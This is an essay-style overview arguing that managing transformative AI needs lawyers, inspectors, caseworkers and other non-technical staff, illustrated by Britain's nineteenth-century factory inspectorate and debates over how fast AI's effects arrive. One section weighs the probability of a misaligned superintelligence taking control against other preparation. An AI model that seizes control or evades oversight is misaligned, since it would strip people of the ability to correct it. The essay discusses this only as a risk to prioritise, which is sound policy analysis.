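# The non-technical workforce for managing transformative AI: governance, policy and economic adaptation

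## The argument that managing AI needs far more than technical researchers

The non-technical workforce for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of people who deal with AI's effects on society but do not build, train or test AI systems. It includes lawyers who draft AI rules, inspectors who enforce them, officials who brief ministers, caseworkers who help people after a layoff, and many teachers, managers and press officers. Debate about the dangers of advanced AI has mostly centred on a much smaller group, the researchers who try to make the systems safe. Several writers on AI risk now argue that this focus is too narrow because, if AI changes every part of society, every part will need people to handle the change.

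Benjamin Todd made the argument briefly in May 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation he co-founded. He said the prospect is "something more like the complete transformation of every aspect of society", though people easily take AI to be a problem for technical researchers alone. He compared the change to the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, but gave no calculation for the factor of ten. He was more guarded in an interview with Jay Michaelson, where he said there was "at least a chance" that AI able to do a remote worker's job would arrive within two to five years and bring change on that scale.

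Todd then listed problems that call for other skills. Stopping a small group from using AI to gain lasting power is largely a matter of social science and geopolitics, and he thinks it needs many non-technical people. Work on engineered pandemics, which faster technological progress could bring closer, mainly needs engineers and people who can build companies. AI systems that might be sentient raise questions for philosophers and lawyers, and outer space needs rules before anyone settles it. Todd also named gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will slowly lose influence as firms and governments come to depend on AI instead of them. He regards this as more a problem of social structure than of engineering.

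80,000 Hours had already widened its published priorities a year earlier, when *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) put AI-enabled power grabs near the top. Todd still counts an older concern, loss of human control over AI, among the most important and neglected risks. He gives Jess Whittlestone as an example of someone who came to the field from outside. She studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, and later ran AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

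### The terms

Whittlestone also helped clarify the term "transformative AI", which means AI whose effects on society are comparable to or larger than those of the Industrial Revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, list four definitions then in use. The earliest, which Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2016, makes this comparison, while a looser one requires only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power".

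The comparison with the Industrial Revolution sets a high bar. Electricity changed daily life almost everywhere, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone class it as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads into many uses and leads to further inventions. Yet on their reading of long-run output figures, no single technology, including electricity, had as broad an effect as the Industrial Revolution. A person can therefore believe that AI will be used in every office and classroom without believing that it will be transformative in this sense.

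AI alignment is the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. AI governance is wider, and covers the laws, standards, institutions and practices by which societies direct the development and use of AI. The effect of these laws depends on institutional capacity, which is an organisation's ability to carry out its tasks. Capacity requires staff, skills, money, legal powers and workable procedures. A regulator with many inspectors still has little capacity if they have no legal right to enter the premises they need to inspect.

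### Reverse alignment

In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White (2026) reach much the same conclusion as Todd by looking at institutions. Glen Weyl and Chris White work at Microsoft Research, James Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago who also does research at Google, and a coalition of 23 people contributed to the essay. They argue that a perfectly aligned system could still do serious harm if democracies, economies and legal systems were not ready for it. They call the missing preparation "reverse alignment", which means deliberately redesigning institutions, norms, skills and rules so that a society can use AI safely and share the benefits. The Full Stack Alignment Task Force similarly argues in *Co-aligning AI Institutions* that an AI system which does exactly what its operator wants will still go wrong if the operator is a company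 or state whose aims conflict with everyone else's.

Weyl and colleagues describe three failures that result from neglecting institutions. The first is "productivity without prosperity". A general-purpose technology brings broad benefits only after heavy spending on new processes and skills, and where that spending lags, employers reorganise work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move. The second is "execution without verification". When text, images and code cost almost nothing to produce, the scarce resource becomes the human attention needed to check them and answer for them. The third is "capacity without constraint". AI lowers the cost of surveillance, investigation and enforcement, which mostly helps the executive branch of government, and unless rights of appeal and civil liberties keep pace, bureaucracies drift towards central control.

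The first of these seems to need trainers and caseworkers, the second reviewers and auditors, and the third judges, court staff and legislative analysts. But several of the essay's twelve "grand challenges" also rely on cryptography and technical standards, such as credentials that let someone prove they are a real person without revealing who they are. Todd's pandemic work needs engineers too. Both sources make a case for work outside alignment research, but a fair part of that work is technical.

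Weyl and colleagues also write that for every dollar spent on making AI more capable, a tiny fraction goes into preparing society, but they give no figures. RadicalxChange's *Reverse Alignment* (2026), a notice for a public discussion held by a foundation that Weyl started, instead says that billions go into aligning AI and almost nothing into institutions. "Almost nothing" seems doubtful. The international fund described in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* totals £27 million, while according to MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*, a group of American funders expects its Humanity AI initiative to bring more than $500 million over five years to the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. These two sums do not show whether alignment or institutions get more, because AI companies also pay for alignment research. The original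 comparison, with spending on capabilities, is better supported. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, puts capabilities research at about 100 times the investment in alignment, and half a billion dollars over five years is also small compared with spending on capabilities.

### Five premises

Neither Todd nor Weyl and colleagues set the argument out in steps. Reconstructed, it has five premises:

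1. The effects of AI reach every sector of society.
2. They arrive fast, over years and not generations.
3. Handling them takes staff.
4. The staff are not there.
5. AI will not do the work itself, or not in time.

Any of these premises could be false. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the whole argument would have only about a one in three chance. But the premises can be partly true, and they are not independent. Two of the connections between them cause problems.

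The first premise is easier to accept in a weak form than in the strong form the argument needs. If AI resembles electricity, it will reach every sector and institutions will have to change, but ordinary hiring and retirement over several decades might supply the people. The case for a special effort therefore depends on the second premise, that the change will be fast. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay from the AI safety organisation BlueDot Impact, compares about 60 years for the Industrial Revolution with perhaps three for transformative AI. That makes the change about twenty times faster, whereas Todd's figure is ten, so these multiples are very rough.

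Speed makes the third premise harder to defend. People take years to train and agencies take years to set up, so the faster AI advances, the less a hiring programme can achieve in time. Dickens makes a version of this argument in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025). He thinks the problems that remain after alignment, including AI welfare, mass unemployment and gradual disempowerment, are so hard that more researchers will not solve them in time if transformative AI arrives within a decade. But his argument is about research, and much non-technical work is not research. Inspecting a hiring algorithm or retraining a clerk does not require settling the nature of consciousness. His doubt still holds for work that is philosophical, but one reader replied that most of the problems on his list are problems of governance and look perfectly solvable.

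Institutions may also need something other than people. Of the precedents that Weyl and colleagues cite, one relied on staff and another mostly on infrastructure. Taiwan placed trained civil servants in its ministries as permanent "participation officers", who kept citizens and officials in contact while policies took shape. India built shared digital systems for identity and payments, which gave hundreds of millions of people access to banking. But failures of its biometric identity check also denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest people in the country. Even a solution built on infrastructure therefore seems to need some staff with the authority to override the system and correct such errors. *Reverse alignment*, a sympathetic response on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the programme as plausible but very hard to carry out, because it works on the building blocks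 of society rather than on one sector at a time.

These sources offer little evidence for the fourth premise. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on alignment and control at around 1,000, with only tens on many other AI risks. These figures cover specialists in a small field and don't show how many labour inspectors or court clerks a country has to spare. A commenter on Dickens's essay suggests a different explanation for the shortage, estimating that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists for these problems tomorrow, but none has. If that is right, the shortage exists because employers have not chosen to create the posts.

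The fifth premise is in tension with the first two. An AI that can upend the labour market in three years can presumably also process benefit claims and draft regulations. The argument therefore requires a period in which AI can cause the disruption but people cannot yet use it, or trust it, to manage the disruption. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that systems too weak to create these problems may also be too weak to solve them, and that by the time systems are strong enough, the problems have already arrived. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) similarly argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people cannot always leave such challenges to future AI systems. Treaties are the obvious example, since drafting one faster does not make governments agree to it.

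Neither Todd nor Weyl and colleagues estimate how many people the work would take in total. Todd was advising individuals on their careers, and he told them that one more person would help, which could be true whether the total need is five thousand people or five million. An estimate would have to start from the tasks. For example, the number of inspectors a regulator needs depends on how many AI systems it must check in a year and how many hours each check takes.

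### Should technical work come first?

Some people accept most of this and still think that scarce money and talent should go to alignment. They argue that if developers build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, preparing institutions will add little whether or not it is aligned. In their view, a misaligned superintelligence would take control whatever regulators or schools did, while an aligned one could deal with unemployment and space law better than any ministry could.

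The view has serious backing. *The Problem* reports that research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls alignment one of the most urgent technical challenges today. Greg Colbourn, in an online exchange with Moorhouse about *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the chance of takeover by a superintelligence at around 90% and concluded that this risk outweighs every other item on that paper's list.

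Supporters of the wider view first attack the second, optimistic case. Most alignment researchers try to make a system do what its developers or users intend. A superintelligence aligned in this sense would serve whoever controls it. *Alignment is not all you need* points out that this leaves open whether rivals race each other into careless deployment, whether the winner shares power, and how people without jobs keep any bargaining power. The optimistic case works only if "aligned" means that the system acts well towards everyone, which is a far more demanding goal. Dickens, who is critical of the research agendas on these problems, thinks almost nobody is working on that goal.

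Moorhouse's reply to Colbourn uses arithmetic to address the first case. Let *p* be the probability of takeover. Work against takeover gains value in proportion to *p*, and other preparation in proportion to 1 − *p*, because it matters only if people stay in charge. Take one person who puts *p* at 60% and another who puts it at 1%, and assume that the two kinds of work are equally tractable and neglected. The first person should rate work against takeover 60 times as highly as the second does, but should rate the other work about 0.4 times as highly (40 divided by 99). The first person should therefore value the two kinds of work in a ratio of 60 to 40, which is no reason to drop either. Moorhouse added that a crash on the way to the church would ruin a wedding, but couples still do not spend nearly their whole budget on car safety.

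Colbourn objected that car crashes are rare, and redid the calculation with a 90% chance of takeover. The other work is then worth about a tenth of what it is worth to the optimist, and its value relative to takeover work is 10 to 90. The comparison therefore depends heavily on *p*. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* draws the line in about the same place, arguing that if the danger is tens of percent rather than near-certain, the problems that would outlast a solution deserve attention now. For a donor, or a graduate who could go into either field, a high enough estimate of takeover does favour work against it. That argument has less force for an employment lawyer, who could not do alignment research anyway.

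Work against takeover need not be technical. Colbourn proposes an enforced global moratorium on superintelligence because he doubts that anyone can align it. Dickens also leans towards a pause but has doubts about whether it is achievable. Todd wants a pause at some point and thinks somebody has to build political support for it first. A moratorium needs negotiators to agree its terms, inspectors to check data centres and politicians willing to defend it at home. So even the people most afraid of takeover need a non-technical workforce, though one with a narrower job.

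## How Britain staffed its response to the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution, which Todd uses as a comparison, is a good test of whether handling a great economic change takes staff, because Britain at first tried to regulate its factories without any. Industrialisation began around 1760. Parliament passed the first factory law in 1802 but paid nobody to enforce such laws until 1833. At the tenfold speed Todd describes, that 31-year gap would shrink to about three years.

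### Unpaid visitors

The early cotton mills depended on children. Parishes sent orphans and paupers to the mills as apprentices, and owners housed them in dormitories and worked them very long hours. Physicians in Manchester, who had been fighting local outbreaks of fever, pressed for rules, and Sir Robert Peel, himself a mill owner, took a bill through Parliament. The Health and Morals of Apprentices Act 1802 limited apprentices to twelve hours' work a day and banned night work. Owners also had to whitewash and ventilate their mills and have the apprentices taught to read and write.

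Enforcement fell to the local magistrates, who had to name at least two visitors for the mills in their area, one a magistrate and the other a clergyman. Prosecutions were rare, and the fines ran from £2 to £5. In *Two steps forward, one step back*, the former factory inspector David Eves blames the choice of enforcers. Many magistrates owned mills, some clergymen had mill owners in their congregations, and visitors did not like to confront their neighbours. Arthur (2018) notes in *The Capture, Release and Recapture of Occupational Health and Safety* that mills also came to use fewer apprentices and more steam power, which left many of the Act's provisions with little to regulate.

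The Manchester physicians asked for paid officials before the 1802 Act, and in 1815 the reforming mill owner Robert Owen proposed paying visitors from county funds. This would have been a better design, but Parliament dropped the idea both times. Instead, it amended the existing system in 1819, 1825 and 1831, for example by barring magistrates who owned mills from hearing cases. The historians Peter Bartrip and P. T. Fenn, whom Arthur quotes, defend the original choice by arguing that there was no precedent in 1802 for a central, paid inspectorate. That is a fair defence of the 1802 Act, but it is weak for the 1819 Act because Parliament had Owen's proposal by then.

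The Reform Act of 1832 changed who sat in Parliament, and a royal commission then exposed the hours children were still working. The Factory Act 1833 attributed the failure of earlier laws partly to a lack of officers "whose special Duty it was to enforce their Execution".

### Four inspectors for the whole country

The 1833 Act barred children under nine from most textile mills. It limited those under thirteen to nine hours of work a day and 48 a week, and required them to have two hours of school a day. The king appointed four inspectors at £1,000 a year, a high salary. They could enter mills, question workers, make regulations and try offenders as magistrates did.

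The four factory inspectors had just over 3,000 factories to cover across England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland, according to an official list, or about 750 each. Robert Rickards had most of northern England and Scotland, and Eves writes that he died from overwork within three years.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Administration of Labor Laws and Factory Inspection in Certain European Countries* (1914) has the most detail on the inspectors' workload. By 1839 there were 4,438 factories, or more than 1,100 per inspector. The inspectors told Parliament that travel, letters and meetings left them only 50 to 100 days a year for inspection. To visit every factory once a year, each inspector would have had to see 11 to 22 factories on each of those days.

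In practice the factory inspectors relied on 15 junior officers called superintendents, who were instructed to visit each factory three times a year. That works out at nearly 900 visits a year each, or three to four every working day. Because of an oversight in the Act, superintendents had no right to enter a mill, and owners often turned them away. Superintendents also paid their own travel costs, which encouraged them to rush. One visited 27 mills and travelled 47 miles in a single day.

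The inspectors faced problems that more staff would not have solved. The law's requirements depended on a child's age, but England had no system of birth registration when the Act took effect. Children needed a medical certificate of age and fitness, and the inspectors found certificates from vets and barbers, as well as children trading them with one another. Parents who lived partly on their children's wages saw the inspectors as enemies. Magistrates were reluctant to punish local manufacturers. Of 458 convictions that the inspector Leonard Horner reported in 1836, 345 brought a fine of £1, and the public nicknamed the Act the "sovereign remedy" after the one-pound coin, the sovereign.

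The character of the staff also mattered. One inspector kept away from the factories and just asked the owners whether they were obeying the law. He told his superintendents to approve certain mills whose own registers showed violations.

Between 1834 and 1843 the inspectors brought 4,145 prosecutions and won 3,401 convictions. The penalties totalled £6,895, or about £2 per conviction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics account is highly admiring of the first inspectors, but it describes these cases as a tiny fraction of the offences committed. *Factory Acts*, an article on a university wiki, reports that the number of children in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the years after the Act. Some of that fall may reflect evasion, since a false certificate could list a twelve-year-old as thirteen.

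The inspectors' reports may have achieved more than their prosecutions. The inspectors reported to the Home Secretary every six months, and their experience contradicted the owners' prediction that regulation would ruin the industry. In 1844 Parliament made many of the specific changes they had asked for. Superintendents, renamed sub-inspectors, gained the right of entry. Fines rose, surgeons chosen by the inspectors took over the certificates, and the law extended to women's hours and to guards on dangerous machinery. In exchange, the inspectors lost their powers to make regulations and try cases.

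### Setbacks, new powers and more staff

The rule on machinery led to a long fight between inspectors and mill owners. Steam engines drove the machines in a mill through rotating overhead shafts, which could catch a worker's clothing and kill. In 1854 the inspectors told owners to fence all of these shafts, citing 128 serious accidents in three years, 35 of them fatal. Owners replied that a shaft more than seven feet above the floor was already safe, and formed a national association to resist. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, suspended the instruction and then restored it. In 1856 Parliament narrowed the rule, even though the inspectors had evidence, legal powers and a court ruling on their side. By Eves's account, Parliament did not repair the damage until 1891.

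In 1867 Parliament extended regulation to workshops with fewer than fifty workers. The government doubted that it could appoint enough inspectors for so many small premises, so it gave the job to local sanitary authorities. They had no duty to enforce the law, and many did not, much like the visitors after 1802. In 1871 Parliament made the factory inspectorate responsible for workshops. The inspectorate by then had 35 inspectors and sub-inspectors. An Act of 1878 consolidated the law and extended it to almost all of manufacturing, and the inspectorate got its first chief.

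Britain appointed separate officials for other dangers, often decades apart. The factory figures in the table below for 1905 and 1908 come from a minister's written answer in Hansard (1908), the record of Parliament, and those for 1910 come from Winston Churchill's answer as Home Secretary in Hansard (1911).

| Date | Field | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Cotton and woollen mills | Unpaid local visitors |
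| 1833 | Textile mills | 4 inspectors |
| 1839 | Textile mills | 4 inspectors and 15 superintendents for 4,438 factories |
| 1840 | Railways | First railway inspectors |
| 1843 | Coal mines | 1 inspector |
| 1863 | Alkali (chemical) works | 1 inspector and 4 sub-inspectors |
| 1870 | Elementary schools | Elected local boards begin to hire teachers |
| 1870 | Civil service as a whole | Open competition becomes the normal way into most departments |
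| 1871 | Factories and workshops | 35 inspectors and sub-inspectors |
| 1872 | Public health | Every local sanitary authority must appoint a medical officer |
| 1875 | Explosives works | Specialist inspectors at the Home Office |
| 1893 | Factories and workshops | First 2 women inspectors |
| 1905 | Factories and workshops | 154 posts |
| 1908 | Factories and workshops | 200 posts |
| 1910 | Factories and workshops | 200 posts for 295,427 premises |
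| 1911 | National insurance | New commissioners and their staff run sickness insurance; labour exchanges pay unemployment benefit |

Inspection was a small part of this growth. Teaching took far more people, because a class needs a teacher every day, while a factory needs an inspector only a few times a year. Inspection also reached some workers much later than others, and farms had no general safety inspectors until an Act of 1956, which followed a year with 183 deaths.

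From 1839 to 1910 the factory inspectorate's staff grew about tenfold, from 19 to 200, but the number of premises grew 67-fold. The number of premises per official therefore rose from about 230 to nearly 1,500. This comparison makes the later service look worse than it was, because most of the premises in 1910 were workshops and the staff had clearer legal powers. Staff made about 383,000 visits that year, or some 1,900 each, but about a fifth of factories and workshops received no visit.

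In the 1870s trade unions also campaigned for inspectors from the factory floor, arguing that enforcing workshop rules required less education than the service demanded. The existing inspectors resisted at first. By 1912, according to Hansard (1913), assistant inspectors made up 53 of the 188 general staff who carried out visits.

### MacDonagh's model and its critics

Historians disagree about why this kind of growth happened at all. The jurist A. V. Dicey had explained it by changes in public opinion, and, as Kamenka (1989), in *Bureaucracy*, recounts, gave much weight to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and his followers. Bentham wanted to judge every law by its effect on people's happiness. MacDonagh (1958), in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, proposed instead that government grew largely through its own momentum. Oliver MacDonagh had studied the regulation of ships that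 carried emigrants from Britain and Ireland, and he generalised from it to a model with five stages:

1. Somebody exposes a social evil, such as disease and hunger on overcrowded ships. The public finds it intolerable and Parliament passes a law against it, often in a weakened form.
2. The law turns out to have changed little, and the government appoints special officers to enforce it. Parliament passed the first Passenger Act in 1803, but the first such officer started work in Liverpool only in 1833.
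3. The officers learn from daily experience where the law fails. They press for stronger powers and for a central body to direct them, which in the case of emigration came in 1840.
4. The officials stop expecting any one law to end the problem and come to see regulation as slow, continuous work.
5. They seek and obtain discretion to make detailed rules themselves, and they begin systematic research to support those rules.

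The early history of factory law fits MacDonagh's model well. The 1802 Act belongs to the first stage, the 1833 Act to the second, and the inspectors' campaign for the 1844 Act is a clear example of the third. The later stages fit less neatly. Factory inspectors could make rules from the start and lost that power in 1844, whereas the model puts such discretion at the end. The model also has no place for the retreat over fencing in 1856. MacDonagh expected some of this, and Arthur quotes his warning that the exact sequence was "perhaps rarely present" in real cases.

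Henry Parris (1960), in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, welcomed MacDonagh's attempt to find a general pattern but objected that MacDonagh had left too little room for ideas, above all Bentham's. Edwin Chadwick, once Bentham's secretary, served on the commission that led to the 1833 Act, so the decision to use paid inspectors was not simply a reaction to events. Parris agreed with MacDonagh that inspectors, once appointed, took a leading part in making new law.

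Jenifer Hart made a sharper attack in a 1965 article, *Nineteenth-Century Social Reform: A Tory Interpretation of History*. She argued that MacDonagh and like-minded historians made reform look almost automatic, as if an evil only had to become intolerable for government to remove it. People had long tolerated many of these evils, and somebody had to persuade others that the evils were wrong and could be put right. Leaving out this persuasion makes it seem that progress needs no particular effort.

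The factory record mostly supports Parris and Hart on the period before 1833. Parliament knew about the children in the mills by 1802 and had proposals for paid enforcement, but it took another three decades and a change in the electoral system to act on them. MacDonagh's account is more convincing for the period after 1833, when the inspectors became a permanent lobby for better laws. If a country waits for institutions to develop on their own, the longest delay may therefore come before it appoints its first official.

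### Engels' pause

While Parliament was building up its inspectorate, most workers gained little from industrial growth. Friedrich Engels described their condition in a book published in 1845. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, gave his name to the period. Robert Allen, an economic historian at Oxford, compared output per worker with the real wage, meaning pay after allowing for prices:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
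|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Real wages did not grow from 1800 to 1830. Allen estimates that the share of profits in national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% by the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about 50%.

Allen explains both halves of the table with a model of the whole economy. New technology made each worker more productive, which had much the same effect as adding workers, so capital became scarce relative to labour. Firms could not easily replace one with the other. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2, so a 10% change in their relative price changed the proportions in which firms used them by only about 2%. Scarce capital therefore earned a higher return, and its owners took a larger share of income.

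The same process eventually ended the pause. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved roughly a fifth of their income. As profits rose, investment grew from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By mid-century the capital stock had caught up with the technology, and wages then rose with productivity. Population growth was also necessary for the pause, because each new worker needed equipment and housing. When Allen ran the model without population growth, wages kept pace with output almost throughout.

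Other economic historians dispute the size of the pause, its cause, or both. Gregory Clark believes that real wages grew faster, and output more slowly, than Allen's figures imply, which would make workers the main winners of the period. Allen replies that Clark's wage series also contains a pause, though a milder one. Other explanations rely on events outside Allen's model. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars pushed up food prices, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. Allen suspects that these events were incidental, since his model reproduces the main trends without them.

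The most direct challenge is Nicholas Crafts's *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2020). Crafts agrees that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because wages can be adjusted for the prices of what workers buy, such as bread and rent, or for the prices of what they produce. If bread becomes more expensive relative to cloth, a weaver's purchasing power can grow more slowly than output per weaver even though the employer pays out the same share of revenue as before. Crafts finds that, by the second measure, wages grew about as fast as productivity in the medium term. He attributes the slow growth of both to modest technical progress, and says economists should look elsewhere for an example of fast labour-saving technology cutting labour's share.

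This result complicates the use of the period as a warning about AI. If Crafts is right, workers' living standards did lag behind output, but rapid automation was not taking income away from labour as a whole.

### How much harm came from the delay

On Allen's account, introducing factory laws, unions and schools earlier would have done little for wages. His model omits all three, yet it reproduces both the stagnation and the recovery. The model cannot measure the effect of institutions it omits, so this does not prove they were irrelevant. But Allen also gives a specific reason to doubt that schools would have helped. Pay gaps between occupations stayed roughly constant, so employers do not seem to have been competing for more educated workers.

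If food prices were a large part of the problem, which is consistent with Crafts's distinction between the two wage measures, Parliament could have helped by repealing the Corn Laws sooner. The delay was a failure of policy, but it had little to do with staffing, because repeal needed votes in Parliament and no inspectors.

The delay in appointing inspectors mattered more in the mills. The 1802 Act banned night work for apprentices, but for 31 years no paid official enforced it. Earlier inspectors would probably have spared many children some of that night work, though the experience of the 1830s suggests they would have struggled without birth records or magistrates willing to impose serious fines. The deaths from machinery after the 1856 Act were due more to the owners' political strength than to a shortage of staff, since the remedy was simple and inspectors were already in place.

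Low wages and weak enforcement also made each other worse. A family that could not live on the parents' pay had a strong reason to buy a false certificate for a child, which no inspector could remove. Late and understaffed institutions plausibly explain a good part of the overwork of children after 1802, some of the injuries, and little of the stagnation in pay.

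## How fast AI's effects are arriving, compared with the Industrial Revolution

Britain's first paid factory inspectors started work 62 years after Richard Arkwright opened his cotton mill at Cromford. If AI is changing society ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did, a country today has about six years to appoint equivalent inspectors. But people mean different things by "ten times faster", and some of those things are changing very fast while others have barely changed.

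### Where "ten times faster" comes from

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the comparison before Todd. Megan Crouse (2025) reports in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* that he told *The Guardian* AI would bring change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him making the same comparison on a podcast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. There he said the change would happen over a decade instead of a century.

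Hassabis claims that AI will bring ten times the change of the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time. In a conversation at Stanford University, published by McDowell (2026), he calculated that this is a hundred times the rate of change, and added that even a hundred was probably too low. Todd's claim of an Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed sounds similar, but implies a tenth of the hundredfold rate.

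Hassabis does not say what he is counting. He is also talking about the future, since he expects AGI around 2030. At Stanford he complained that economists keep asking him where AI shows up in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare AI's effects with the technological progress of the past century rather than with the Industrial Revolution. They argue that AI will probably drive a hundred years' worth of new technology in less than ten, because of how it will change the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. By their March 2025 estimates, the number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model falls tenfold each year and the supply of chips for it grows 2.5-fold. This hardly affects total research effort while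 AI does little of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, the total starts to grow at close to AI's rate. They expect faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.

To show what a uniform tenfold speed-up would mean, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into one decade, in which the Second World War lasts about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. They do not say that society will change this fast, because people do not think or negotiate faster when technology speeds up, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. In their second picture, technology develops over the century as it did, but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They call this "asymmetric acceleration", and it describes the worry better than a uniform speed-up does.

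The Industrial Revolution is also an unreliable baseline for social change, because how much change people saw depended on when and where they lived. An essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes a hypothetical English labourer who lived from 1760 to 1820. He might have heard of steam engines but still spent his whole life digging ditches. An American born on a Georgia farm in 1865 could have grown up with mule-drawn ploughs and lived to see air travel, a basic welfare state and the atomic bomb. If AI compresses the first of these lives tenfold, an ordinary worker might notice little for six years, whereas compressing the second would fit eighty years of upheaval into eight.

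### The British dates divided by ten

The table below divides the main British gaps by ten. Its last column counts from mid-2022, when AI models could barely produce a coherent line of code, according to Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

| Event | Year | Years after Cromford | Divided by ten | Equivalent year |
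|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cromford mill opens | 1771 | 0 | 0 | 2022 |
| First factory law | 1802 | 31 | 3.1 | 2025 |
| Paid factory inspection | 1833 | 62 | 6.2 | 2028 |
| State schooling | 1870 | 99 | 9.9 | 2032 |
| National insurance | 1911 | 140 | 14 | 2036 |

If one year now corresponds to ten years of the Industrial Revolution, late 2026 corresponds to about 1815, when Britain had a factory law but only unpaid visitors to enforce it. The resemblance to the present depends partly on the chosen starting date, because moving that date by one year shifts the corresponding British date by ten.

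Just over six years is very little time to get to paid inspection. Amodei says that Congress can take several years to act. If it takes three, setting up an agency takes two more, and the first officials then need a year's training, about ten weeks are left for somebody to notice the problem and persuade a legislature that it matters. In Britain the persuasion alone took decades. A modern government can save some time, for example by giving the work to an existing regulator or by recruiting while a bill is still before the legislature.

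How long it takes to train an official depends on the job. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd said that people without an AI background can move into communications, operations or policy posts within a couple of months. But he also guessed that someone who has spent ten years rising through government can help perhaps ten or a hundred times as much as a new graduate. A few months' training is shorter than any of the gaps in the table. Ten years is longer than the gap between the first mill and the first inspector, so a government that wants experienced people by 2028 has to recruit them from other fields.

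The later dates look easier to prepare for. Ten years is enough to pass a schools law and train many teachers, and fourteen is enough to design an insurance scheme and revise it when problems appear.

This shows only how fast a country would have to act to be as late as Britain was. The table also assumes that institutions speed up along with the technology. If AI moved ten times as fast but paid inspection still took 62 years, inspection would begin after 620 years' worth of change at the Industrial Revolution's pace.

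### Amodei's case that policy is too slow

Amodei thinks the mismatch between the pace of AI and the pace of lawmaking is already serious. For more than a decade, AI models have improved predictably as developers gave them more computing power. If that continues for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A bill that Congress began discussing when AI was a novelty could therefore become law after such systems exist.

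He thinks detailed rules written in 2023 and 2024 would probably have missed the real risks, because nobody could yet tell exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so he does not say that legislators should simply have acted earlier. This difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control. Instead of detailed rules, Anthropic backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

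Amodei changed his view as the evidence changed. He says Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved that the most capable systems endanger computer security on a national scale, and he thinks biological risks may soon follow. He welcomes the steps governments are now taking but fears they are "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

His remedy is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Either a public agency or licensed private firms under government inspection would do the testing.

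Amodei has the opposite worry about medicine. He expects that if AI multiplies the number of candidate drugs, they will jam the American and European regulatory processes, which typically take seven to eight years per drug. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting computer simulations in place of some animal tests and parts of clinical trials.

Weyl and colleagues share much of Amodei's concern but object that he lists areas of policy that need "reimagining" without examining what that would involve. The objection seems a little harsh on his testing scheme, which is quite specific about who could block what. It is fair on staffing, because his outline does not say how many testers the scheme needs or where they would come from. Amodei also runs a company that would have to pass these tests, so he has an interest in their design, though he is arguing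 for the government to have the power to stop his own products.

Hassabis says that a rule written for the AI of two years ago would almost certainly be wrong now, and he wants regulation that can adapt quickly. A legislature cannot rewrite a statute every few months, but it can require testing and let officials decide what the tests involve, much as Parliament let the first factory inspectors make regulations. Fast-moving technology therefore shifts work from legislators to expert staff, who still have to be hired.

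### The case that organisations set the pace

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, set out the main alternative view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. The word "normal" is misleading, because they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they did not mean mundane or predictable.

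Their argument divides diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into everyday use, into four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out:

1. Invention: researchers find new methods, such as a better way to train a model.
2. Innovation: companies turn the methods into products for a particular use.
3. Adoption: people and firms decide to use the products.
4. Organisational change: firms and governments alter their processes, structures, laws and norms to suit the new tools. (Narayanan and Kapoor reserve the word "diffusion" for this stage.)

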